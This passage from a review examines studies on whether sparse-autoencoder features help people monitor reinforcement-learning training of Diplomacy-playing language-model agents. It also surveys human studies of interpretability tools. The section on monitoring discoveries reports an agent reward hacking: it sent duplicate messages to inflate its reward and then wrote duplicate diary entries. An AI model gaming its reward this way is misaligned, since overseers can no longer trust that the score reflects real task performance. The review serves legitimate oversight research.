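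The team also appears to have compared every description with the same 48% baseline, although it had collected baseline answers for each set of pairs. Some pairs may mislead people even without a description, for instance because the early excerpt happens to sound more experienced. If people were right on only 20% of the foreign-language pairs before they saw the description, the description did no harm. Comparing each description with the baseline for its own pairs would have shown whether it did.

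A larger problem is how the team chose the excerpts. For a behaviour that supposedly increases, they took the late excerpt from passages that showed it and picked the early one at random. Suppose the agent speaks like an emperor in 5% of excerpts throughout training, so the claim that this increases is false. The late excerpt will still contain imperial language because it was selected for that, while the early one will contain it only 5% of the time. A reader who believes the description will therefore be right on about 97% of pairs.

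The task therefore tests whether people can recognise the behaviour, and the evidence that it became more common has to come from the correlations over 900 games. Yan and colleagues also tested the AI judges on pairs in which both excerpts were random. The average gain fell from 8 points to 7 for features and stayed at 8.3 for summaries, so the selection doesn't account for most of the judges' average gain. They didn't repeat this check with people.

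Participants always saw each pair first without the description and then with it, which adds some doubt about the results. They may have stuck to their first answer or noticed more on the second reading. Giving the descriptions to only half of the participants would avoid this.

### Two discoveries from monitoring

The features also led the team to two discoveries about the training runs. One concerned the run that stopped improving. Its rewards were similar to those of the successful run until step 9, but a feature linked to the tool for ending a phase of the game began to differ between the runs at step 6. The feature became much more active in the successful run as the agent learned to use the tool, but hardly changed in the other run. A simple classifier using 20 features distinguished games from the two runs with an AUC above 0.8, where 0.5 is chance, while the rewards were still similar.

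An engineer watching this feature might have stopped the failing run three steps earlier, but the team already knew which run had failed when it looked for differences. Two successful runs will also come to differ in wording and habits, so a classifier that can tell runs apart doesn't necessarily detect failure. Researchers would have to set a threshold on some runs and test it on others to find out how many false alarms the feature would raise.

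Once someone knows that the tool matters, counting how often the agent uses it is simpler than running an SAE. But the SAE's features can draw attention to the tool before anyone thinks to count its uses.

The other discovery came from the successful run, where one feature tracked duplicate messages. These became more frequent late in training. The agent had an obvious incentive to send them, since 50 extra messages earned as much reward as capturing a supply centre. While investigating, the team noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. A text search confirmed both trends.

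Yan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model exploited a flaw in the reward for messages and then carried the behavior over to diary entries, which were similar but unrewarded. The timing fits, but they didn't test the cause. The evidence for their interpretation would be much stronger if the diary entries stayed normal in a new run without the reward for messages.

This discovery also suggests a kind of usefulness that the volunteer test couldn't measure. The feature pointed to one odd habit, and people who knew the environment found another by reading further. The volunteers had neither the full transcripts nor that knowledge.

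### Descriptions as advice to a player

The team also tried the descriptions as instructions by adding ten of them, with three example messages each, to the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. The model's average score was 43.65 with the descriptions and 38.20 without them, a gain of about 14%.

The paper's statistics don't match its description of the experiment. The text gives ten games per condition and reports t = 2.91 with a probability of 0.006. If the published ranges of ±8.06 and ±2.24 are standard deviations and each condition has n games, then

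t = (43.65 − 38.20) / √((8.06² + 2.24²)/n)

This gives 2.06 for ten games per condition and 2.91 for twenty. The reported probability also fits twenty. Either the team ran 40 games in total, or it used the total of 20 as the size of each group. In the second case, the correct probability is about 0.05 to 0.07, depending on the version of the test, and the result is borderline.

The comparison also can't show that the descriptions themselves caused the difference, because the longer prompt included 30 sample messages from a trained agent and a statement that the listed behaviours are associated with success. A fairer control would receive advice of the same length based on behaviours that didn't change in training. Scores varied far more with the advice than without it, so the advice may have helped much more in some games than in others.

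Two of the ten items, one on opposing Germany and one on taking calculated risks, closely match descriptions from the AI summaries, although the paper attributes all ten to groups of features. The description about risk had lowered the volunteers' accuracy by 26 points. A description that people can't use to date an excerpt may still be good advice for a player, though the experiment didn't test the items separately.

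### Other studies with people

Yan and colleagues believe theirs is the first study to test whether people can use SAE features for a practical task. Such controlled studies are rare. The audits with natural language autoencoders measured how well AI auditors performed, and most studies with human participants collect opinions.

The closest comparison is a small test in *SAEExplainer*. Three people read a feature's description and two similar texts, only one of which activated the feature, and had to pick that one. Over 50 features, where guessing would get 25 right, they averaged these scores:

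| Source of the descriptions | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default descriptions | 31.0 |
| Activation oracle | 31.7 |
| GPT-5, from Neuronpedia | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Neuronpedia | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 |

Someone guessing would get 31 or more right about 6% of the time, so the default descriptions were barely useful for this task. The better results show that people can use a good description even when the wrong answer is a hard negative. However, the test measures predictiveness, and an overseer rarely needs to choose between two texts.

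Such studies are small partly because they take a lot of time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which tested features of an image model, 21 people worked out what two features meant and then predicted the features' activations on parts of ten images. The two features took them 25 minutes on average. The researchers then removed responses from people whose two descriptions were both missing or very vague, which probably makes the predictions look better than they were.

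Crowdsourcing allows larger studies, but raters make mistakes and labelling can be expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, a version of *Beyond Top Activations*, found that paid raters mislabelled about 13% of images. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images, raters with that error rate would mark about 9 of those 10 correctly, but would also wrongly mark about 129 of the others. Labelling every image for a single description would cost about $600. By choosing the most informative images and combining the ratings statistically, the researchers cut the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. The raters supplied labels for scoring the descriptions, but didn't use the descriptions for a task of their own.

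In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) watched five PhD students use SAE features to investigate a model that sorts news articles by topic. The students could see short excerpts on which each feature fired and how often the model made mistakes on those articles. The study had no comparison group, but the students' complaints help explain the Diplomacy results. They often asked for the full article, because an excerpt didn't always show what the feature meant or whether the model had really made a mistake. The feature also may not fire as before when an excerpt is pasted into the tool by itself, since words outside the excerpt can affect it. Several students also wanted to study related features together, which supports grouping them.

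In studies with ordinary users, people's reactions are a poor substitute for measuring what they do. Participants in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) saw what a chatbot had inferred about them, such as their demographic group. Nine found this engaging and seven felt the system had become more transparent, while five were uncomfortable with it. These reactions matter for product design, but they don't show whether anyone understood the chatbot better.

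In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. One group saw scores for traits such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity, which the researchers computed from the model's activations, and a comparison group didn't. Participants' own expectations differed from the scores on 11 of 15 traits, so the display gave them information they didn't have. Those who saw the scores liked the display and trusted the chatbot more, but it didn't change how they revised their instructions. For an overseer, greater trust without better decisions could be harmful, especially if the scores are wrong.

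This pattern extends beyond features. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, about half of which gave participants an explanation. The explanations didn't significantly improve the decisions. Most of that research concerns explanations of single predictions, such as which parts of an X-ray influenced a diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether feature descriptions help auditors. Still, the result is a good reason to measure auditors' decisions as well as ask for their opinions.
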